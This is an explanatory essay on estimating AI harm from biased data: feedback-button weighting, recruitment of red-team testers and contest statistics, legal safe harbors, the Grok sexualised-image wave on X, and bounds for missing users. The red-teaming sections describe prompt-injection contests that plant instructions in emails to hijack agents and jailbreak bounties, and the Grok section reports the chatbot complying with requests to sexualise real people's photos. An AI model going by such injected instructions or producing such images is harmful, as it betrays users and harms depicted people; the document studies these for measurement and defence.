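An operator measuring user satisfaction can try to correct for the people who don't click. A standard method is post-stratification. The operator divides conversations into groups, estimates satisfaction within each group from its ratings, and averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's share of all conversations. Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic, using software that turns each prompt into an embedding and clusters similar embeddings.

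Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 conversations are about writing and 2,000 are about health. Users rate 2% of the writing conversations, and 90% of those ratings are positive. They rate 10% of the health conversations, and half of those ratings are positive. Altogether, 244 of the 360 ratings are positive, or 68%. But health provides more than half of the ratings and only a fifth of the conversations. Post-stratification corrects for this:

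0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

Like simple inverse-probability weighting, this works only if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each topic are equally likely to click. Suppose 1,000 conversations about one topic receive 10 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. Each row below fits those counts exactly.

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Ratio of the two click rates |
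|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| 67% | 1.5% | 6% | 4 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 10% | 8 |

In the last row, for example, 1.25% of 800 satisfied users gives 10 thumbs up, and 10% of 200 dissatisfied users gives 20 thumbs down. The operator has two counts but needs to find three numbers: the share of satisfied users and the two click rates. If dissatisfied users are *k* times as likely to click as satisfied ones, then

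share satisfied = k ÷ (k + thumbs down ÷ thumbs up)

Here, the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up is 2, so the answer depends only on *k*. Collecting 100 times as many ratings in the same proportions wouldn't help, because all four rows would still fit.

Morandi and Viswanathan solve this by starting with rough assumptions about how often people rate. They assume that satisfied users rate about 7% of their conversations and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, and their model allows for error in both figures. With a ratio of 2.5, the formula gives 56% satisfied in the example. Their typical range for the ratio, about 1.4 to 4.6, gives results from 41% to 70%.

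They tested this in the same simulation that showed the weakness of weighting by topic. They counted a response as satisfactory if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the true share of satisfactory responses.

| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied click rates | Plain average of ratings | Weighting by topic only | With assumed click rates |
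|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Morandi and Viswanathan's summary puts the plain average's error at 25 to 43 points, but their detailed results range from 2.5 to 43. With the assumed click rates, the error was 4 to 13 points. When the highest ratio was 10, four other statistical models without these rates were wrong by 22 to 33 points. One overcorrected, estimating that 85% of responses were satisfactory when the true figure was 62%.

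The first row shows the danger of assuming the wrong click rates. Satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click there, so weighting by topic was almost exactly right, while the model with assumed click rates corrected for a difference that didn't exist. Its estimates were also imprecise. With the highest ratio set to 10, its 95% interval for the share of satisfactory responses ran from 38% to 72%.

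All of these results come from simulated users, who rated about 17% of conversations at that setting. Morandi and Viswanathan cite rates of 0.5% to 5% for real products. They dropped about half of the conversations because the software couldn't assign them to a clear topic. An operator that did the same might lose its rarest requests.

The simulated users were also more reliable than real ones, because they gave a thumbs-up only to responses that GPT-4 had scored as good. If real people press thumbs-up for flattery, correcting for who clicks gives a better estimate of how many people like the flattery, but it doesn't show whether the answers were good for them.

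An operator also has to assume click rates, because its dashboard counts thumbs up and thumbs down but not the satisfied people who never clicked. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest starting by assuming that half of users are satisfied. In the example with 10 thumbs up and 20 down, this implies that dissatisfied users click twice as often as satisfied ones. With that ratio, the formula gives 50% satisfied, which is the starting assumption. They argue that the method isn't circular because it allows for a wide range of click rates. That range makes the estimate appropriately uncertain, but it adds no information about the people who didn't click.

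Morandi and Viswanathan expect the click rates to stay valid for new versions of a model as long as the buttons don't change. A change in reputation could break this assumption. Suppose half of an assistant's users are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs up while 4% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs down. After a scandal, dissatisfied users become angrier and 8% of them click, so 1,000 conversations now bring 10 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. An operator that still assumes dissatisfied users are twice as likely to click would halve the 40 thumbs down to 20, calculate 10 ÷ (10 + 20), and conclude that satisfaction had fallen from 50% to 33%, although people were as satisfied with the answers as before.

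Morandi and Viswanathan recommend catching such errors by comparing the estimate with a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged separately. The operator would need to choose these conversations at random, including unrated ones. In the scandal example, about half of them would still be satisfactory, so the operator could see that people's clicking habits had changed.

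## Who volunteers or is paid to test and rate models

Feedback buttons collect ratings from whichever users choose to click. A developer that wants more control can recruit people, paid or unpaid, to look for faults or compare answers. But recruits also choose whether to take part, and each method of recruiting attracts different people.

### Four ways to recruit testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 US crowdworkers, 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. The workers saw a short list of example topics but otherwise chose their own approach. Anthropic encouraged them to avoid topics they would find too upsetting. It assigned them to models at random and didn't tell them which one they were talking to.

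A public chatbot-testing exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, drew 2,244 people in August 2023, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Most were convention-goers willing to stand in line, though one organiser also flew in 220 students. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each person had 50 minutes. One of the about 20 tasks, described in KQED's *Thousands of Hackers Just Tried to Break AI Chatbots*, was to make a chatbot reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret.

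The security company Gray Swan runs open contests on its website. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The contestants tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails, without the agents' final answers revealing the attack.

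*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a much more selective program, a bug bounty in which Anthropic offered to pay outsiders for a single method of getting Claude past its safeguards on ten forbidden questions about weapons. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their available time, experience and ethical judgment. About 183 became active, including professors, experienced contractors and newcomers.

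| | Crowdworkers, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | Gray Swan contest | Anthropic bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 324 | 2,244 | 464 | 183 active |
| Reward | Usually $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations | Graphics card for winners | $40,000 prize pool | Up to $15,000 per report |
| Recorded work | 38,961 attempts | Over 165,000 messages | 271,588 attempts | 113 reports, about 4,720 hours |

The figures in the last row don't share a common unit. An attempt in the 2022 study was a whole conversation, while one at DEF CON could take many messages. The bounty's hours are an estimate based partly on testers' reports, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

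None of these groups resembles the public. Of the 115 crowdworkers who filled in a demographic survey, none was under 25 and two were 65 or older. About two-thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check whether people from different backgrounds found different faults.

### A few people do most of the attacking

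About 50 of the crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks in the 2022 study. In the Gray Swan contest, the top 50 users made about 88% of the attempts. They averaged nearly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the other 414 people. The 50-minute limit at DEF CON probably spread the work more evenly.

A single person can change what a contest finds. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest group succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, and all 63 attacks in it came from one user. If that user hadn't taken part, the models might have looked noticeably safer.

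How people are paid also affects what the busiest ones do. Unlike the bounty, which paid for results, crowdwork paid for each set of conversations. This rewarded speed, and some crowdworkers produced many near-identical, low-quality attempts.

The concentration of work didn't undermine the main comparisons in the 2022 study. Ganguli and colleagues reached the same conclusions after adjusting for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill. Random assignment had helped, because the best attackers couldn't choose which model to attack. But random assignment doesn't make the overall success rate apply to other attackers.

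### Fewer successes without a safer model

Developers often report the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Like a harm rate, this figure depends on whose attempts are in the data.

Suppose skilled testers succeed in 5% of their attempts on a model and beginners succeed in 0.5%. Before the next contest, the model gets a reputation for being hard to break, and another company offers a larger prize. Most of the skilled testers move to the other company's model.

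| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by skilled testers | 2,000 | 400 |
| Their successes | 100 | 20 |
| Attempts by beginners | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Their successes | 40 | 40 |
| Overall success rate | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The success rate has halved, but the model is as easy to break as before. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal this. To separate them, the organiser needs a measure of skill that doesn't come from the same results, such as how well each person does against an older model that stays in every contest.

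The success rate also depends on whether the denominator is attempts or submissions. In the Gray Swan contest, people could try an attack, look at the answer, and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Testers who submit only their best work would raise the second figure even if the model were no weaker.

Developers also decide whose attempts count. When Anthropic tested a later version of its safeguards, it included only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The rule was meant to exclude people who might be using the bounty's access for something else, which is reasonable because harmless queries would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. But it would also exclude a tester so skilled that the safeguards rarely blocked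 their attacks.

### What affects turnout

Larger prizes seem likely to attract more testers, but none of these projects tested this by varying the prize at random. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest with a $171,800 prize pool, almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts. The later contest offered $40,000 and had 464 participants. Both offered about $86 per participant, as one would expect if money determined turnout. But the earlier contest also lasted longer and included more models, and two contests aren't enough to separate the effects of prize, length and number of models.

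Anthropic ran a public demo of its safeguards in February 2025. According to its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. The company announced cash prizes on the third day. Four people passed all eight levels, none of them before the sixth day, and one used a method that worked on every question. The prizes may have attracted better testers or kept people trying, but everyone had also had more time to learn. The earlier bounty had ended with no such success, though it used a different system and different questions.

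Skilled testers now have many other places to earn money. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the top payout in OpenAI's separate security bounty is now $172,000. Not everyone who finds security flaws in software is good at breaking a model's safeguards, but some people can do both, and their time is limited.

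Expected difficulty may also matter. In the Gray Swan contest, Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break, with a success rate of 0.5%. It received about 12,000 attempts, while the average for the 13 models was nearly 21,000. People may have given up on it after a few failures and moved to easier targets. Its reputation can't have been the cause, because the site gave each model a random name for each participant to reduce selection bias.

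Between 130 and 160 different people tried most of the models in the contest, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between that number and the success rate. This is good evidence that the gap between 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't just due to how many people tried, though their skill and effort may still have differed between models. Joining late may also have inflated the success rate against OpenAI's o3, which entered the 2025 contest after people had been practising on the other models.

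The effect of a model's brand is easier to see outside such contests. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that most independent testing focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. OpenAI's were widely used, and researchers could run Llama on their own computers without the risk of losing an account. This claim came from the researchers' experience rather than a count of studies. If it was right, a company may have had few published faults in 2024 because few people were testing its models.

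### Protecting independent testers

Testing a chatbot's safeguards often means asking it for things that the company's terms forbid. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images.

These cases show that suspensions happened, but not how many people avoided testing because of them. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with people who had chosen to do safety research, and they acknowledge that this excluded anyone who was too worried to start.

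They propose a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing faults. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith. Under the technical one, it would also avoid suspending these testers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or an independent process could review suspensions afterwards.

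Companies restrict access partly to stop people who want to cause harm, and a request for dangerous information looks much the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. Someone could also claim to be a researcher after getting caught. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, including whether they reported the fault responsibly, so malicious users wouldn't qualify. This test works better for lawsuits, which come later, than for account suspensions, which a company may have to decide on within minutes.

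*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) extended the proposal by calling for standard fault reports, legal protection covering many more kinds of fault, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a tool that can send one report to several organisations. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three let people report anonymously. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which channels existed.

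Since 2024, developers have offered testers more protection and more money, but often to people they select. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties, published a standard promise that AI companies can make to good-faith testers. CyberScoop reported that the promise builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research.

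In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a public safety bounty that covers hijacked agents and some other kinds of abuse but excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles through private programmes. Its biology bounty requires an application, a non-disclosure agreement and an existing ChatGPT account, and in July OpenAI doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic's successor to its 2025 bounty is invite-only, according to the company's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

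These restrictions make it less likely that a successful method will reach people who would use it to make a weapon. They also mean that a biologist who stopped using ChatGPT over privacy concerns can apply only if they kept their account. Higher rewards won't bring in people who can't meet the conditions or don't want to sign the agreement.

### Paid raters and upsetting material

Developers also pay people to compare answers to ordinary, non-adversarial prompts. Unlike Chatbot Arena's visitors, these raters work for money, but their backgrounds still affect the results. For the PRISM dataset of 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rate the answers. How the models ranked depended on who was in the sample.

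The groups also brought up different topics, so two groups might give different ratings even if they would agree about the same answer. PRISM recruited participants through Prolific, so even a sample that matches a country's age and sex distribution leaves out people who would never sign up for paid studies.

A newer dataset, Community Alignment, contains almost 200,000 comparisons by raters in five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who released it in 2025, found that people's preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading models. Recruiting a representative group is therefore only part of the solution, because when both answers take the same view, a rater who holds a different one can't express it.

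Raters who find the material upsetting may skip it or quit, which would leave the judgments to people it bothers less. We have very little direct evidence of how often this happens. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) asked 20 people from often-stereotyped groups to make a model produce harmful content. One asked to stop ten minutes before the end of the 45-minute session, but a single early exit can't establish a dropout rate. The work was demanding, with average scores of 8.4 for effort and 5.75 for frustration.

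In the same small study, these people succeeded in 52 of their 82 attempts, or 63%, with prompts averaging only 17 words. The rate isn't comparable with those from the Gray Swan contest, which used different models and a different definition of success. But people who know a stereotype from experience may need little technical skill to recognise when a model repeats it, while an expert in security might miss it.

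In Anthropic's 2022 study, people who reviewed the conversations reported few negative emotions, and some called the work fun. But the well-being survey was optional, and Anthropic sent it only after reviewers had completed ten tasks, so anyone who found the first few conversations unbearable and quit would not have received it. Reviewers could also see a preview of harmful text and skip the conversation. This was a sensible protection, but it may have left the worst conversations to be labeled by the people who minded them least.

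### When finding one fault is enough

Many security researchers would reply that testers don't need to be representative, because one successful attack is enough to show that a model is vulnerable. In Anthropic's demo, a single method worked on all eight questions. This proved that such a method existed, and would have done so without the other 338 participants. For finding attacks like this, a group of unusually skilled people is better than a random sample of users.

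CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a later exercise in which DEF CON's organisers asked testers for major flaws missing from a model's published description, instead of isolated failures. A tester who finds such a flaw gives the developer something to fix, whatever the success rate.

The argument fails when testers find nothing. If each tester independently has a chance *p* of finding a fault, the chance that at least one of *n* testers finds it is

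1 − (1 − p)^n

For a fault that 1% of testers would find, 183 testers have an 84% chance of discovering it and 50 have a 39% chance. If the only people who would notice it stayed away, the remaining testers have no chance of finding it, however many more like them are added. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks involving computer code in their 38,961 attempts, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's own staff also found kinds of attack that worked but weren't in the crowdworkers' data. A report that nobody broke a model is therefore informative only if it also describes who tried and for how long.

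A developer who wants to know how often something will go wrong also needs a representative sample, or at least a comparable one. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers far more information than attackers usually have, and warn that the resulting success rates don't measure security in real use. The rates also exclude accidental harm, such as bad advice to someone who wasn't attempting an attack.

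The choice of testers can matter long after a contest ends. Anthropic used the 2022 crowdworkers' choices to train a model that scored how harmful an answer was, and used those scores to train other models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes its public competitions as a source of the attacks it uses to test new models. Dziemian and colleagues limited their benchmark to nine attacks for each model and scenario, which keeps any one combination from dominating, but the benchmark can't include an attack that nobody at the contest thought of.

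An evaluator can compare models without relying on whoever volunteers. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to break each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Differences in who volunteered can't explain that gap, though a team with other skills might have found a cheaper way to break any of the four.

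## Grok's image editing and the people harmed without using it

Everyone who rates or tests a model has used it, but the people whose photographs strangers altered with Grok around the turn of 2026 may never have used Grok or even heard of it.

Grok's maker, xAI, also owns the social network X, where the chatbot has a public account. Anyone can mention the account under a post, and its answer appears in the same thread. xAI introduced image editing in December 2025. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) that someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it elsewhere. After the change, a single reply under the person's own photo on X could do all of this.

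Requests surged after 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in the New York Times that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine (*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images, New Estimates*, 2026). Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis during one ten-minute period, according to the German broadcaster DW.

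X at first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account warned at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Nolan (2026) reported that X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers on 8 January, and that the account posted an announcement of the limit the next day. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the account from editing real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block all users from generating such images on X in places where they are illegal, according to a statement quoted by DW. These restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website.

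Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content despite moderation speed* (The News International, 2026) reports that by October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. It also cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users asked for them and said the people did not consent.

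### Did Grok's reputation attract the requests?

Grok already had a permissive reputation. Mexico Business News' *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown* describes a philosophy of minimal moderation and a "spicy mode" with fewer limits on adult content. When Awan and colleagues surveyed people's reasons for choosing an assistant, Grok also stood out for its content policy. Some people therefore plausibly came to Grok expecting it to make sexual images of real people.

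But this is an inference. The Times counted images, and its figures don't show why people asked for them or how many of those people were new to Grok. The editing tool had just come out, it didn't yet require a subscription, and Musk had advertised it to a huge audience. Grok's reputation was much older, so it can't by itself explain a sudden jump in images at the end of December.

A newer, more specific reputation fits the timing better. Every image Grok posted showed other users that it would comply, and the request above each image gave them wording to copy. X could test this by comparing accounts that had seen such images with similar accounts that hadn't. Outside researchers would struggle to do so, because X turned down Fontana and colleagues' request for data in late 2025. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

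### What X's user metrics would have shown

A satisfaction score measures what the requester thought of the picture, and retention measures whether the requester came back. An image that humiliates someone is a success by both measures if the requester wanted it. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and other events may have contributed to the surge, but a company that watched only engagement would have seen no sign of a problem.

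Refusal rates can also overstate how well a safeguard works. Conger and colleagues found that after the mid-January restrictions, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A count of refused bikini requests would have made the safeguard look effective.

Many requests also contain no obviously sexual words. Fontana and colleagues found people asking Grok to open two shirt buttons, make a dress transparent or change someone's pose. In 75% of the cases they identified, the changes fell into two or more categories. A filter that checks only the text of each request, not the photograph, could miss most of what is wrong with the request.

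The person requesting an image often hadn't written the post it came from. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, someone other than the original author had mentioned Grok. These figures include ordinary questions, and the author of a post isn't always the person in the picture, but they still suggest that feedback from requesters would rarely come from the people depicted.

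Some victims had used Grok themselves. Bouchaud describes a teenager who posted a picture of herself with a harmless request to Grok, and other users then asked it to sexualise the picture. She might have liked her own result and rated it highly. Even a survey of every Grok user would miss this harm if it covered only people's own requests.

Public posts can include complaints that these metrics don't count. On 5 January, one woman responded on X to a sexualised image of herself, demanding that it be deleted and saying she hadn't given permission. A count of thumbs-down ratings wouldn't have included her complaint.

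### How researchers estimated three million images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. It randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January, then used AI to help identify sexualised images. An image counted as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual.

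The AI-assisted analysis found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH applied that share to the roughly 4.62 million images Grok had posted in those 11 days:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

Each image in the sample therefore represented about 231 on X. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which gives an estimate of 23,338 such images on X.

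With a truly random sample of this size, chance alone would move the main estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, and its 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes in classification could matter more. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026) gives the classifier's F1 score as 95%. This score combines precision, the share of flagged images that are sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the classifier flags. If both were 95%, the false alarms and missed images would cancel out, and the estimate of 3 million would be right. But precision of 91% and recall of 99% would give almost the same F1 score, and the true number would be about 2.8 million. If precision were 99% and recall 91%, it would be about 3.3 million.

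The Times used a narrower definition and reached a lower figure. It used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then had people check a selection. Based on 525,000 images posted between 1 and 7 January, it estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The two estimates are compatible because CCDH also counted men and children.

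X and xAI didn't respond to the Times's request for comment. X had said the previous week that it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity, but that wasn't a response to the estimates. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

### From images to people

CCDH didn't estimate how many of the three million sexualised images lacked the consent of the people in them, as an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily noted, so the figure can't be used as a count of victims. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example.

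One person can also appear in many images. Before it closed, the website Mr. Deepfakes hosted about 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. At that ratio, 3 million images would depict about 265,000 people. But the ratio may not hold for images on X, where people could alter a stranger's photo in seconds. At an average of three images per person, the total would be a million people. A researcher could narrow this range by grouping sampled images made from the same original photograph, though this would not link different photographs of the same person.

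Both counts cover only public posts by Grok's account, so they omit images that people made privately in the app or on the website. Those services continued to allow sexual content after the restrictions. Someone planning to blackmail a classmate would have good reason to use them rather than post a public request, so the private images may differ from the public ones in purpose as well as number.

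Samples also change as people delete images. Gilmour (2026) reports in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* that 29 of the 101 sampled images that appeared to show children were still available on 15 January. A researcher who drew a sample that day would probably have found far fewer such images, although Grok had made the same number.

### What continued after the restrictions

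Fontana and colleagues studied the period from 19 February to 27 March. They used ten research accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times and saved about 20 recent conversations on each visit. They collected about 2 million conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok made an image.

The vision-language model Qwen3.5 could examine 50,041 of these. It flagged 2,643 in which the user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher, working alone to limit how many people saw the material, then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding 57 cases in which the requester claimed to be the person depicted lowers the share to 2.94%.

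| | Dates | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person, where Grok complied | 3% |

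The fall from 65% to 3% doesn't measure how well the restrictions worked. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request as well as a sexualised result, so they would have counted fewer cases even in January. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions and don't claim that the problem shrank or grew.

Missing images could also change the estimated abuse rate. The model couldn't retrieve the pictures in 1,436 of the 51,477 conversations, perhaps because users or X had removed them. The rate would be 3.0% if none of those conversations involved abuse and 5.8% if all of them did. The sample also underrepresents busy periods, because each visit captured about 20 conversations however busy Grok was. If abuse was more common at those times, the estimate is too low.

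The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases. About 81% of the people depicted appeared feminine. The model classified 23% as private individuals, but that figure is very uncertain because a check found that only 52% of its labels for people's public roles were right.

### Why complaints can't give a total

To complain, a victim has to find the image, recognise that it is fake or altered, know where to report it and expect reporting to help. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X in which copyright complaints got images removed quickly, while reports of non-consensual nudity got none removed within three weeks. Someone who knew this might report a copyright violation instead, and X would then not count the case as a sexual-image complaint.

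Reports can also go to several places. In Britain, Ofcom directs people to the platform, the Internet Watch Foundation for child abuse material, Report Remove for under-18s and the Revenge Porn Helpline for adults. Adding up their totals could count one victim several times while still missing victims who never reported.

The number of complaints can rise even while the number of victims falls. Suppose 10,000 people are victims in one month and 1% report it, which gives 100 reports. After heavy news coverage, the number of victims falls to 6,000 but 3% report it, which gives 180. Changes in the law can also raise the number of reports. Sharing intimate images of someone without consent was already illegal in Britain, and on 6 February 2026 it became illegal to create such an image or ask for one. Any rise in police reports after that date may partly reflect the new offence.

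Complaints are still useful for finding individual cases and noticing a sudden problem. They also show whether a platform acts once it knows about an image, which no estimate of the total can show.

### Asking children whether it happened to them

Surveys can reach victims who never complained. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos surveyed nationally representative samples of households, including a child aged 12 to 17 and a parent or caregiver in each. The rate was 1 in 25 in some countries, but Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) mistakenly gave that as the rate for all 11.

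In September, UNICEF published a larger report, *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), which drew on surveys of about 21,000 internet-using children in 21 countries. An estimated 1.1 million children in nine of those countries said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them, according to The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social*. This figure and February's cover different numbers of countries, so comparing them doesn't show whether the problem shrank. The first round of surveys, in 2020 and 2021, had no questions about AI, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with.

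The nine-country surveys included about 9,000 children, or roughly 1,000 per country. If 40 of 1,000 children said yes, the 95% confidence interval for a simple random sample would run from about 2.8% to 5.2%. A household survey that picks several children from the same neighbourhoods would usually be less precise.

These surveys give the number of children affected, which CCDH's image count can't. But a child who sees a fake picture in a group chat is unlikely to know which program made it. The surveys took place in 2024 and 2025 and didn't include the United States, the United Kingdom or any EU country, so they can't show how many children the wave of Grok images affected.

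Some victims also don't know that an image of them exists, which makes survey estimates too low, but mistaken reports can raise them. Suppose 2% of children are victims and four-fifths of them know it, so 1.6% of all children correctly report it. If 1% of the other children also say they are victims because they misunderstood the question or believed a false rumour, the survey would find a rate of about 2.6%, which is higher than the true rate.

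The September report also found that, across all the kinds of online sexual abuse it covered, victims reported fewer than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about more than 40%. The most common reason for staying silent was not knowing where to go or whom to tell. Some children may also not have disclosed abuse in the survey, and UNICEF believes the true numbers are probably far higher.

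The survey focuses on internet users, so it leaves out children who never go online. They can still appear in a school photograph or a relative's post, and someone else can alter the picture.

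## How to estimate harm among people absent from the data

UNICEF's surveys could count children who had never used an image generator because their questions were about the child's own life rather than a product. An operator could also survey people who left its chatbot or never tried it, but it would first have to decide which of three things it means by "harm among people who aren't in the data."

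Harm among people absent from the data could mean the number of people who were harmed before they left. Those people can describe what happened, and the operator may still have some of their conversations. It could also mean the harm that deterred users would have experienced if they had used the system. That harm never occurred, so estimating it requires either an experiment that leads some of them to use the system or a model that extrapolates from the people who did. Or it could mean what deterred users lost by going without help or getting it elsewhere, which requires information about their lives outside the system.

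An assistant that deters people can reduce harm among its own users while increasing harm overall. Suppose a strict assistant deters 1,000 people with sensitive needs, 100 of whom would have come to harm if they had used it. Half of the 1,000 go to a more permissive assistant, where 75 come to harm. The other half get no help, and 40 of them come to harm as a result. In total, 115 of the people deterred come to harm, 15 more than if they had all used the strict assistant.

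### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing people

In the earlier example, 10,000 people tried a system and 1,600 of them left. Of the 8,400 who stayed, 111 were harmed. If the operator knows nothing about the people who left, it has to assume that anywhere from none to all of them could have been harmed. The overall rate of harm is therefore between 1.1% (111 in 10,000) and 17.1% (1,711 in 10,000).

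The economist Charles Manski has worked on such bounds since the 1980s. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them from a basic law of probability:

overall rate = rate among people observed × share observed + rate among people missing × share missing

Only the harm rate among the missing people is unknown, and it must lie between 0% and 100%, so the range for the overall harm rate is as wide as the share of people missing, which is 16 percentage points here. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range, which would still run from 1.1% to 17.1% with 10 million users in the same proportions.

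The range would be much wider if it covered people who never tried the system. Suppose another 5,000 people wanted a chatbot but avoided this one because of its reputation. Even with perfect records on the 10,000 who tried it, the rate for all 15,000 could be anywhere from 1.3% to 34.6%. The operator would also need a source other than its logs to find out how many people stayed away.

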